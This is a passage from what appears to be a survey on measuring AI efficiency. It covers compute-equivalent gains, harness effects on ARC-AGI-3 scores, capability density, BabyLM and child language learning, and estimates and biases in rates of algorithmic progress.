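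Compute-equivalent gains are hard to use when recipes have different ceilings A. If one recipe levels off at 60% and another at 70%, no amount of reinforcement learning with the first will reach 65%, so the second recipe's gain at that score is infinite. A recipe that only raises B or lowers C_mid has a finite gain, so one efficiency figure can't describe both kinds of improvement.

Khatri and colleagues used the early part of a run to predict its later performance, and the prediction closely matched a 100,000-GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence for the curve at this scale, but the scale is modest, since DeepSeek-V3 took 28 times as many chip-hours to train. Khatri and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, and the survey reports that it matched and then passed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning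 compute. The larger model probably also had far more compute behind it before reinforcement learning began, so this result doesn't mean its reinforcement learning was six times as efficient.

### One model, two scores

The third uncounted input is inference, the computation a trained model does when someone uses it. Test scores depend on how much inference the tester allows and on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The harness determines what information the model receives and what it can carry over from one step to the next.

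ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. It scores models on how efficiently they solve the games compared with humans. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for the model. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and the system compressed long histories.

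| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

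The model's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with no new training. More reasoning also made the test cheaper in most cases, perhaps because a model that has worked out how a game works wastes fewer moves. So the effort setting doesn't measure the inference budget, and runs that cost more don't always score higher.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra are consistent with its finding.

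TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. The like-for-like improvement is therefore 55 points, not 92.

The effect of the harness can't be meaningfully converted into training compute. At the slope assumed in the earlier worked example, 0.8 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, going from 62.7% to 99.9% would be equivalent to about 100 million times the compute. Going to 98.6%, the Adapter score at maximum effort, would be equivalent to about 47,000 times. These figures are huge and inconsistent because the conversion applies a training-compute curve to a change in the model's memory, at scores too close to 100% for it to work.

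### Comparing systems at an equal inference budget

If a model's score depends on how much compute it may use per task, its capability is a curve of score against compute. One system may be better with a budget of one dollar per task and another with a budget of a hundred, so a comparison should give either the whole curve or the budget used.

The budget can be measured in FLOP or dollars. Generating an answer takes about 2 × active parameters × tokens in FLOP, and the token count should include hidden reasoning and rejected attempts. DeepSeek-V3 can use 11 tokens for the same compute as one token from Llama 3.1 405B, so giving both models the same number of tokens would not give them equal compute. Dollars are easier to observe and matter more to a buyer, but they also reflect chip prices and profit margins.

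With scores at several budgets, an analyst can compare systems' scores at a fixed budget or their costs at a fixed score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the second approach. It tracks the price of reaching a given level on tests of science, maths and software engineering, and fits an exponentially falling trend. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task, so readers can make either comparison.

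The analyst also has to choose a harness. A shared harness gives every model the same interface, but it may suit some models badly. A developer's own harness shows what its model can do in practice, but part of the result then comes from the developer's engineering. ARC Prize plans to publish both kinds of result and label them. For a forecast of what people will be able to do with AI, the best harness available at each budget is more useful, as long as testers put similar effort into finding one for every model.

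The software around a model still affects its results when budgets are equal. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test by Robocurve in which Astra controlled robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the same limit on calls to the model, new control software raised the number of successes from 5 in 10 attempts to 10 in 10, though this is a small sample. The average AI cost per attempt also fell, from $164.34 to $12.72.

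Unequal inference budgets also distort estimates of training efficiency. In the earlier example, system A scored 60% and B scored 70% with ten times A's training compute, which made A 2.8 times as efficient as B. Suppose B had also used ten times as much inference compute per question as A, and would have scored 62% with A's inference budget. A would then need 1.3 times its own training compute to match B at equal inference, which would make A 7.9 times as efficient.

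## Comparing systems by parameters and by amount of data

Parameter and training token counts are often easier to find than compute figures, so many comparisons divide capability by one of them instead. Capability per parameter matters to someone who has to fit a model onto a phone or pay to run it, and capability per token matters to someone who is short of training text. Neither ratio measures how well a developer used a compute budget, and one model can score higher than another on one ratio but lower on the other.

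### Two models with one budget

Suppose a developer trains two models by the same method on the same corpus and spends 6 × 10^23 FLOP on each, about Chinchilla's budget. The small model has 20 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens. The large model has 250 billion parameters and trains on 0.4 trillion. With the corrected coefficients, the Chinchilla formula predicts almost the same loss for both.

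To measure a system's efficiency per parameter, one can estimate how many parameters a model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to match the system's loss, then divide by the system's actual parameter count. To measure its efficiency per token, one can estimate how many tokens a 70-billion-parameter model would need to match that loss, then divide by the number of tokens the system was actually trained on.

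| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 20 billion | 250 billion |
| Training tokens | 5 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
| Loss penalty for size | 0.126 | 0.052 |
| Loss penalty for data | 0.047 | 0.119 |
| Predicted loss | 1.990 | 1.988 |
| Parameters needed with 1 trillion tokens | 56 billion | 60 billion |
| Efficiency per parameter | 2.8 | 0.24 |
| Tokens needed with 70 billion parameters | 0.81 trillion | 0.86 trillion |
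| Efficiency per token | 0.16 | 2.2 |

The small model looks about 12 times as efficient as the large one per parameter, while the large model looks about 13 times as efficient per token, even though the developer used the same method for both. The two models are equally efficient per FLOP, but both waste compute, because a model with about 20 tokens per parameter would reach the same loss with a bit under 60% as much.

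A company with millions of users would still choose the small model, since generating a token with the large one takes 12.5 times as many operations. A developer with only 0.4 trillion tokens of usable text could train the small one this way only by repeating the text. The exact losses are extrapolations, because the runs behind the formula had at most 16 billion parameters, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), but the reversal doesn't depend on their exact values.

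### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, turned the comparison per parameter into a formal measure, capability density:

density = N_ref(S) / N

Here N is the model's number of parameters, S is its benchmark score, and N_ref(S) is the number of parameters a reference model would need to score S. An 8-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

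Finding N_ref takes two fitted curves. The team trained small reference models, of 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law for their loss on the answers to benchmark questions. Models this small score near chance, so the team used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score. The team then used both curves in reverse to convert a score into a loss and the loss into a number of parameters, assuming the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens.

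Among 29 open models, the highest density reached so far doubled about every 3.3 months. The team's example is its own MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which came out four months after Mistral-7B and matched or beat it with about 35% of the parameters. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, density grows about elevenfold a year.

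The measure is less reliable than the smooth trend suggests. The largest reference run used about 50 billion tokens, so the 1-trillion-token reference model is a twentyfold extrapolation. The team also trained the reference models on the corpus of MiniCPM-3-4B, one of its own models and one of the densest on its chart. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models.

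With mixture-of-experts models, the analyst also has to decide which parameters to count. Dividing by active instead of total parameters would make DeepSeek-V3 18 times as dense.

### Why density rises

The small model in the example above has a density of 2.8 by this kind of measure, and it got there only by training for longer, so longer training could explain part of the rise in density. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better training data. For example, Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion.

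The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much the extra tokens contributed. For a model of 8 billion parameters, going from 1.4 to 15 trillion tokens raises density from 1.2 to 2.9, a factor of 2.4. But reported densities rose from below 0.1 for Llama-1 to about 3 for the best models of 2024, a factor of more than 30. Unless extra tokens affect benchmark scores far more strongly than they affect loss, most of the rise came from other causes, such as better text, better methods or training that resembled the tests.

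A comparison with compute also suggests that longer training leaves much of the gain unexplained. If the parameters needed for a given capability fell elevenfold a year while the compute needed fell sixfold, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, training tokens must have risen about 1.8-fold a year. This is only a plausibility check, because the two rates come from different sets of models.

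*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found less progress per FLOP. It estimated roughly the best score that developers achieve at each level of training compute, using thousands of models from 2022 to 2026. Limits fitted on earlier models still held for later ones on four of six benchmarks, and the limit kept advancing only in maths. On the four stable benchmarks, then, a denser model would mostly be one trained with more compute per parameter. These results are hard to reconcile with a sixfold yearly gain, though the choice of tests may explain part of the difference, since three of the five benchmarks behind the densing law test maths or programming.

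Distillation explains less than one might expect. Xiao and colleagues compared several small models with the larger models they had been distilled or pruned from (pruning removes parts of a trained network). Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The researchers suspect that developers stopped training the others too soon. But the trend line follows the models that set density records, including Gemma-2-9B, which has a density of about 3. Distillation may therefore contribute more to the trend than to the density of a typical compressed model.

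The rise also doesn't extend to every ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested recall of facts, from famous to very obscure, on the theory that a fact nobody can deduce has to take up space in the parameters. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts 1.29 points a month. A similar fit to 30 models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, gave a rise of about 2 points a month.

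Li, who works at the company Pine AI, overstates this result by calling it a falsification of the densing law for factual knowledge, because the law describes the densest model at each date, while Li's regression describes the average one. Li also counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so if newer models refuse more often, the flat trend could hide a gain in knowledge. Still, the contrast with GPQA Diamond is large, and SimpleQA, another factual test, also shows almost no drift, though on only ten models. A small model from 2026 probably reasons much better than an older model of the same size without knowing many more facts.

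### Sample efficiency and the size of a token

Sample efficiency is capability per unit of training data. Analysts usually measure it by how much data a system needs to reach a given level of capability. As *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the tokens. A bigger model is thus more sample-efficient even without any new idea, but it uses more operations per token.

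Tokens are also a poor unit for comparing amounts of text. Developers use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that one word can become several tokens. GPT-BERT, a small research model described below, trained on a billion words, which its tokeniser split into about 1.6 billion tokens. A tokeniser that averaged 1.3 tokens per word would produce 1.3 billion, and the model would look about 1.2 times as sample-efficient although its training text had not changed. The 6ND rule works with either tokeniser, because the model processes every token.

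Words are a better unit within one language, but word counts don't compare well across languages. Chinese writers leave no spaces between words, so the count depends on how software divides the text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a "byte premium", the relative number of bytes each language needs to store the same content. Dutch needs about 5% more bytes than English, and Chinese about 1% fewer.

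### BabyLM

The BabyLM challenge, held yearly since 2023, limits the amount of training text and lets entrants change nearly everything else. Entrants may choose their own text, up to 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. Since 2025, the total text processed in training, counting repeats, may not exceed ten times the track's word limit, because more passes over the same text gave better scores in the 2024 contest.

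*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules do not cap FLOP. The rules also do not fully count the data used to train teacher models. In the 2026 contest, an entrant may use a second model, trained without restriction, to write text or give feedback. The budget includes the words this model writes, but it includes the words the model was trained on only if the entrant distils its output probabilities. A system can therefore stay within the word budget and still benefit from trillions of uncounted words.

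The most recent full results come from Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, since the 2026 workshop takes place in late October. The organisers used GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, as a baseline. In the Strict track, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the winning entry, a diffusion model, averaged 58.4. In Strict-Small, the winner averaged 58.3 and the baseline 57.3. The winning entries therefore showed little or no gain on these tasks over the previous year's best method.

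Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training compute and score in either track. The cap on repeats had removed one of the main ways to use more compute, so this result doesn't show that compute is useless when text is scarce.

The contest has since spread to other languages. Song, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, set a limit of 102 million Chinese words and added a test of knowledge of Chinese characters. Results from such contests are hard to compare with the English ones. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports 85.97% for a French model on a grammar test written for Quebec French, against 80.75% on a different test for the best English entry on the 2026 leaderboard in early May, when entrants still had more than two months to submit.

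### Models and children

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much and still do worse than children on many tests. The ratio is higher for the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B trained on nearly 10 trillion words (at 1.6 tokens per word), about 200,000 times the roughly 50 million a child has heard by age five. But Llama can also write software and answer questions about chemistry, so this ratio doesn't compare inputs at equal capability.

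Models and people can be matched more closely on grammar. The BLiMP benchmark contains pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares published results. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million, while an individual adult scores about 90%. The paper uses adults as the standard because several studies find that five-year-olds already process syntax much as adults do.

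On this evidence, the gap in grammar is modest, and far smaller than a factor of 200,000 suggests. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized corpus, though not yet by mechanisms like a child's. But BLiMP covers common constructions, and on PoSH-Bench, which tests rarer ones that linguists have long debated, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored only 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

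Models and children also get different input. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. A child also has gestures, faces and visible objects to go with the words. Researchers don't agree on what a child-like corpus should contain, and the 2025 Strict-Small winner trained on no child-directed speech. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did as well on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Either the two kinds of text are equally informative about grammar, or children get something from speech that these models miss.

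Children are clearly more efficient than language models per word but may not be per operation, so changing the unit could reverse the ranking here too. Choshen and colleagues decided against a compute limit partly because, by some estimates, BabyLM entries are unlikely to exceed the computation available to a child. Training GPT-BERT's Strict version took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP by the 6ND rule.

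### Chollet's measure

A child also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, which a count of the words the child has heard leaves out. François Chollet generalised this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by building in the solution or supplying unlimited practice, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, and experience is what it has seen or practised since. Generalising is difficult when new tasks are unlike that experience. By this definition, if two systems have the same priors and the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

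This improves on capability per token because it counts the starting point as well as the data. A chess program shouldn't get credit for quickly learning openings that its author wrote into it. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

A more practical objection is that priors and experience have no agreed units. Chollet's formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general procedure can compute that length, so nobody can calculate a real model's exact score. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) notes that one can quantify the definition's terms in different ways. For instance, it is hard to say whether a neural network's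 design counts for more or less than a billion words of text.

Chollet proposed holding these quantities roughly equal instead of measuring them. He argued that a test of general AI should compare machines with humans and assume similar prior knowledge. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on concepts nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and require no language or specialist knowledge.

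ARC controls experience within each puzzle by showing every solver the same few examples. ARC-AGI-3 also scores solvers by efficiency, which provides a rough measure of experience. But neither test controls for what solvers learned beforehand. A person starts with a lifetime of ordinary experience, while a model may have trained on trillions of tokens of text and thousands of practice puzzles that its developer generated to prepare it for the test.

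## Estimating efficiency from published models, and the bias from unobserved quality

Analysts estimate how fast AI is becoming more efficient mostly from published models, because repeating a decade of large training runs under controlled conditions would cost too much. For each model they collect an estimate of its inputs, a measure of its capability and its release date. From these they calculate how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given level of capability. The records leave out the quality of the inputs, because developers rarely describe their corpora and training recipes well enough for an outsider to judge them. The estimated rate depends heavily on how input quality varies with quantity.

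### Efficiency that grows with the calendar

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). They collected language models from about 200 papers, tested 25 more themselves, and ended up with 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023. For each, they had the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the loss on text from Wikipedia or Penn Treebank, an older standard collection.

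They took the Chinchilla formula and let the size and data penalties shrink steadily with the publication date Y, in years since the start of the period:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year·Y) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year·Y)

The constant E is missing because the data were too noisy to pin it down, and adding it back hardly changed the results.

Here β_year is how fast the data penalty shrinks each year for a dataset of fixed size, and β is how fast it shrinks for each unit of ln D. Their ratio, β_year/β, converts a year of progress into the extra data that would have the same effect. The ratio α_year/α does the same for parameters. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two ratios add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency.

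| | Exponent | Yearly term | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α = 0.068 | α_year = 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Data | β = 0.040 | β_year = 0.036 | 0.90 |
| Compute | | | 0.96 |

At a rate of 0.96 a year, the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The study reports a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the median, the compute needed falls 2.7-fold each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

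Almost all of the gain shows up as data efficiency, but this is weak evidence that corpora got better, because neither yearly term is significantly different from zero on its own. A higher estimate for one comes with a lower estimate for the other, and only their combination is stable. Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure can move most of the gain from data to parameters. Even a precise estimate of data efficiency would not show whether the text improved or the algorithms made better use of it, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

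The estimate of the overall rate was more robust. Of about 90 versions of the model tested, the ten that best predicted held-out results gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, but no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain that large.

One unrecorded change was an increase in context length over the period. A model predicts the next token better when it can see more of the preceding text. A rough calculation in the study puts the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts at 10% to 60% of the reduction from all algorithmic progress.

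### The cheapest model at a given score

A simpler method needs no formula for loss. The analyst picks a level of capability, lists each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope of that line is the rate of progress.

Hernandez and Brown used this method on image classifiers in 2020. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* warns that such rates can differ about tenfold depending on whether the threshold is easy or hard. Developers could have reached an easy threshold early on just by using more compute, so better methods seem to add little. A hard threshold might have taken an arbitrarily large amount of compute with the old methods, so better methods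 seem to explain nearly all the progress.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a mean with weights that Scher chose by judgement was 57-fold. The levels disagree widely:

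| Index score to reach | Record-setting models | Period covered | Fall in compute, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

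The line for a score of 45 covers less than seven months but accounts for 30% of the weighted mean (in logarithms). Without it, the mean would be 25-fold instead of 57-fold.

A critic in the comments blamed the high rates on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, because many people think their developers used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean was 44-fold and the median didn't change, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections are stronger. Later models are more likely to have been trained to do well on the benchmarks, and more of them are reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer. Scher also left out many closed models because they lacked reliable compute figures. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would have made the line at that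 level less steep.

Another problem is that the method tracks the lowest compute so far, which can only fall as developers release more models. The line would therefore slope downwards even if the typical model never improved.

Scher says he measures catch-up, or how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with few resources. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. Overall, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic's forecast, for a score of 65 by September 2026, implied a fall of about 13-fold. The two therefore disagreed more about how much of the fall to count as progress than about what the method would show next.

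### How GPT-5 and Grok 4 give 244 million

The high rates in the table have a simple cause. To express a fall in compute as a yearly rate, the analyst raises it to a power:

yearly factor = (ratio of compute)^(1/gap in years)

Ho and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models perform similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that fivefold efficiency gain becomes a yearly factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

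The fivefold difference between GPT-5 and Grok 4 is a difference between two developers, but the formula treats it as a month of progress, which implies that AI became an implausible 244 million times as efficient in a year. Over a gap of two years, the same difference would multiply the yearly rate by 5^0.5 = 2.2, and over ten years by only 1.2. Short gaps magnify any difference between developers, whether it comes from data, method or a bad estimate of compute. When Scher's analysis included Grok 4, the rate rose to about 2 billion at one level and to more than 10^16 at another.

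Pairs of models released further apart in time give more sensible results. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model released about five years later that took about the same training compute and scores much higher on MMLU. Combined with a curve fitted to other GPT models, this comparison implies that efficiency improved by 2 to 5 times a year.

### Deriving the bias

The calendar method avoids this problem by fitting all the models at once, but to do so it assumes that every developer is equally efficient at any given date. In practice, some have better corpora and methods than others. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) analyzes what happens if those differences are related to the amount of data.

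To keep the algebra short, Whitfill drops the constant E and the penalty for size. Taking logarithms then gives

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·Y − β·ε

The new term ε is how far a model's data efficiency lies above the trend for its date. A model has a positive ε if its developer used unusually good text or a method that gets more out of each token. By construction, ε averages zero and is unrelated to the date. The analyst can't observe ε, so they fit ln L using only ln D and Y.

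The bias comes from whatever ln D reveals about ε. Let s be the yearly growth in ln D across the field, and let q be the average rise in ε for each unit by which a model's ln D exceeds the usual value for its date. The best guess at ε from what the analyst can see is then q·(ln D − s·Y), apart from a constant. Substituting this guess for ε and collecting terms shows what the fit will find, given enough models:

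estimated β = β·(1 + q)

estimated β_year = β_year − β·q·s

The true rate of progress is g = β_year/β. Dividing the second estimate by the first and rearranging gives

estimated g + s = (g + s)/(1 + q)

The sum g + s is the yearly growth in effective data, which combines more tokens with better use of each token. If q is positive, large datasets tend to be good ones as well, and the fit credits their size with an effect that partly comes from their quality. The slope comes out too steep, so the measured fall in loss seems to require less growth in effective data than there really was. The analyst knows s from the records, so the whole shortfall lands on g, and progress looks slower than it is. If q is negative, the slope comes out too shallow and progress looks too fast. (Whitfill's proof requires q to be above −1, because below that more data would seem to raise the loss.)

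Whitfill sees arguments for either sign of q. A company with strong data engineering may have both more text and better methods, which would make q positive. But a company with better methods may be able to beat its rivals with a modest dataset and have little reason to pay for more, which would make q negative. GPT-5 and Grok 4 fit this second pattern, with compute in place of data. Filtering also tends to make q negative, since a developer who discards the worst half of a web crawl ends up with a smaller, better corpus.

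### How large the bias could be

Whitfill tested the result by simulation. He took the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, set the true growth in data efficiency at 0.45 a year, and generated random values of ε with a chosen correlation with ln D. He repeated this 1,000 times for each correlation.

| Correlation between ε and ln D | Estimated growth | As a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
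| 0.5 | 0.165 | 1.2 |
| none | 0.45 (the true rate) | 1.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 2.5 |

The formula reproduces both biased results almost exactly when s = 0.95 (datasets grow 2.6-fold a year) and q = ±0.25. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact sizes of the biases seriously because they depend on how much ε varies, which he had to assume.

He also suggests how large the real bias might be. When researchers train models of different sizes with one method on one corpus, data quality can't vary with quantity. Such experiments give a β of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study's estimate was 0.04. If the study's β_year of 0.036 is right and only β is wrong, then data efficiency grew at a rate of 0.036/0.37 = 0.10 a year instead of 0.90. The study would have overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and the real gain would be 1.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. One of the 2024 study's authors, writing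 for Epoch AI, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The ninefold figure does not follow from Whitfill's own theorem, though, because a negative q distorts β_year as well as β. If selection explained the whole gap in β, 1 + q would be 0.04/0.37, or 0.11. With this value and the estimated g of 0.90, the formula gives a negative true g whenever datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew far faster, so AI would have had to become less efficient over the decade. At the growth rate implied by the simulation, selection could have cut β by at most about half without implying negative progress. This limit is rough because the calculation ignores the parameter term, but most of the ninefold gap in β probably has another cause.

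In 2024, Ho and colleagues suggested an explanation other than selection for the difference between the estimates. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that loss falls much more slowly with compute than Hoffmann and colleagues later found, with an exponent of about 0.05 rather than 0.3. The two curves have similar slopes over most of that range, so it is hard to distinguish them using the data, and the fitted exponent was close to Kaplan's. Whitfill also accepts that the estimates could differ for many reasons besides selection.

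Even if selection bias shifted β by only a factor of 1.5, it would matter. With s = 0.95, a true β of 0.06 instead of 0.04 would lower the growth in data efficiency from 0.90 to 0.28 a year.

Whitfill recommends experiments, or else a source of variation that changes how much compute a developer uses without changing how good its methods are. An unexpected delay in a chip delivery might qualify. None of the studies of published models covered here uses such a source, but two try to remove the differences in quality by comparing like with like.

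### Taking the slope from one family

Ho and colleagues (2025) dealt with the confounding by estimating k, the slope in their equation capability = k × ln(compute) + b, only within model families. Two models are equally capable when the rise in b makes up for the fall in k × ln(compute), so if b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of

exp(Δb/k)

They had enough data to estimate the slope k for three Llama families of four models each, and the average was 0.168. They then used this average to calculate b for every model with a compute estimate. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Δb/k is therefore 0.297/0.168 = 1.77, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

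The family used for the slope makes a large difference:

| Family | k | Δb per year | Fall in compute per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

Underestimating k makes the denominator too small, and it also makes Δb too large, because b is whatever compute doesn't explain. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but found no good reason to exclude it.

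The same researchers also fitted a single slope to all models, ignoring families. This raised k to 0.22 and lowered the estimated yearly fall in compute to 2.7-fold (interval 1.1 to 6.5). They expected this, since a single slope attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. When they added the release date to the regression, the estimate rose to 20-fold (interval 7 to 40), which implies a k of about 0.12, below the family average. Whitfill's negative selection, in which more efficient developers use less compute than others at the same time, would produce this pattern. But a slope of 0.12 also matches Llama 3.1, so chance could explain it too.

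Differences in quality between developers don't bias a slope estimated within one model family. But these slopes come from twelve models by one company, and the method assumes that other developers get the same returns to compute.

The models in a family also differ in more than total compute. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each, so almost all the extra compute for the larger model went into parameters. The smaller model is at a disadvantage because it has far more tokens per parameter than is efficient. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the loss above the floor E falls by a factor of 2.7 from the smaller model to the larger, but the same increase in compute would cut it by a factor of only 2.0 if both models had an efficient balance of parameters and tokens. This imbalance should make the slope for Llama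 3.1 too steep, if anything, yet it is the shallowest of the three, so something else must make it shallow. One possibility is that Meta's later training helped the small models more than the large one.

### Developer and period effects

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took a different approach and estimated each developer's efficiency directly. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After adjusting the scores for guessing, they fitted

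log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

There are three periods of roughly equal size. Each of the ten main developers has its own effect, while smaller developers are grouped and each group shares one effect. The residual is what remains for each model. Dividing an effect by 0.789 converts it to tenfold increases in compute, so an effect of x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.789).

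The effect for the last period relative to the first is 0.692, which gives a factor of 10^0.877, or 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold a year. The middle period's effect, 0.702, is almost the same as the last period's, so on this evidence all of the shared progress came before mid-2024.

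The developer factors compare each company with the group of small developers:

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60.5 |
| 01-AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 |
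| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 |

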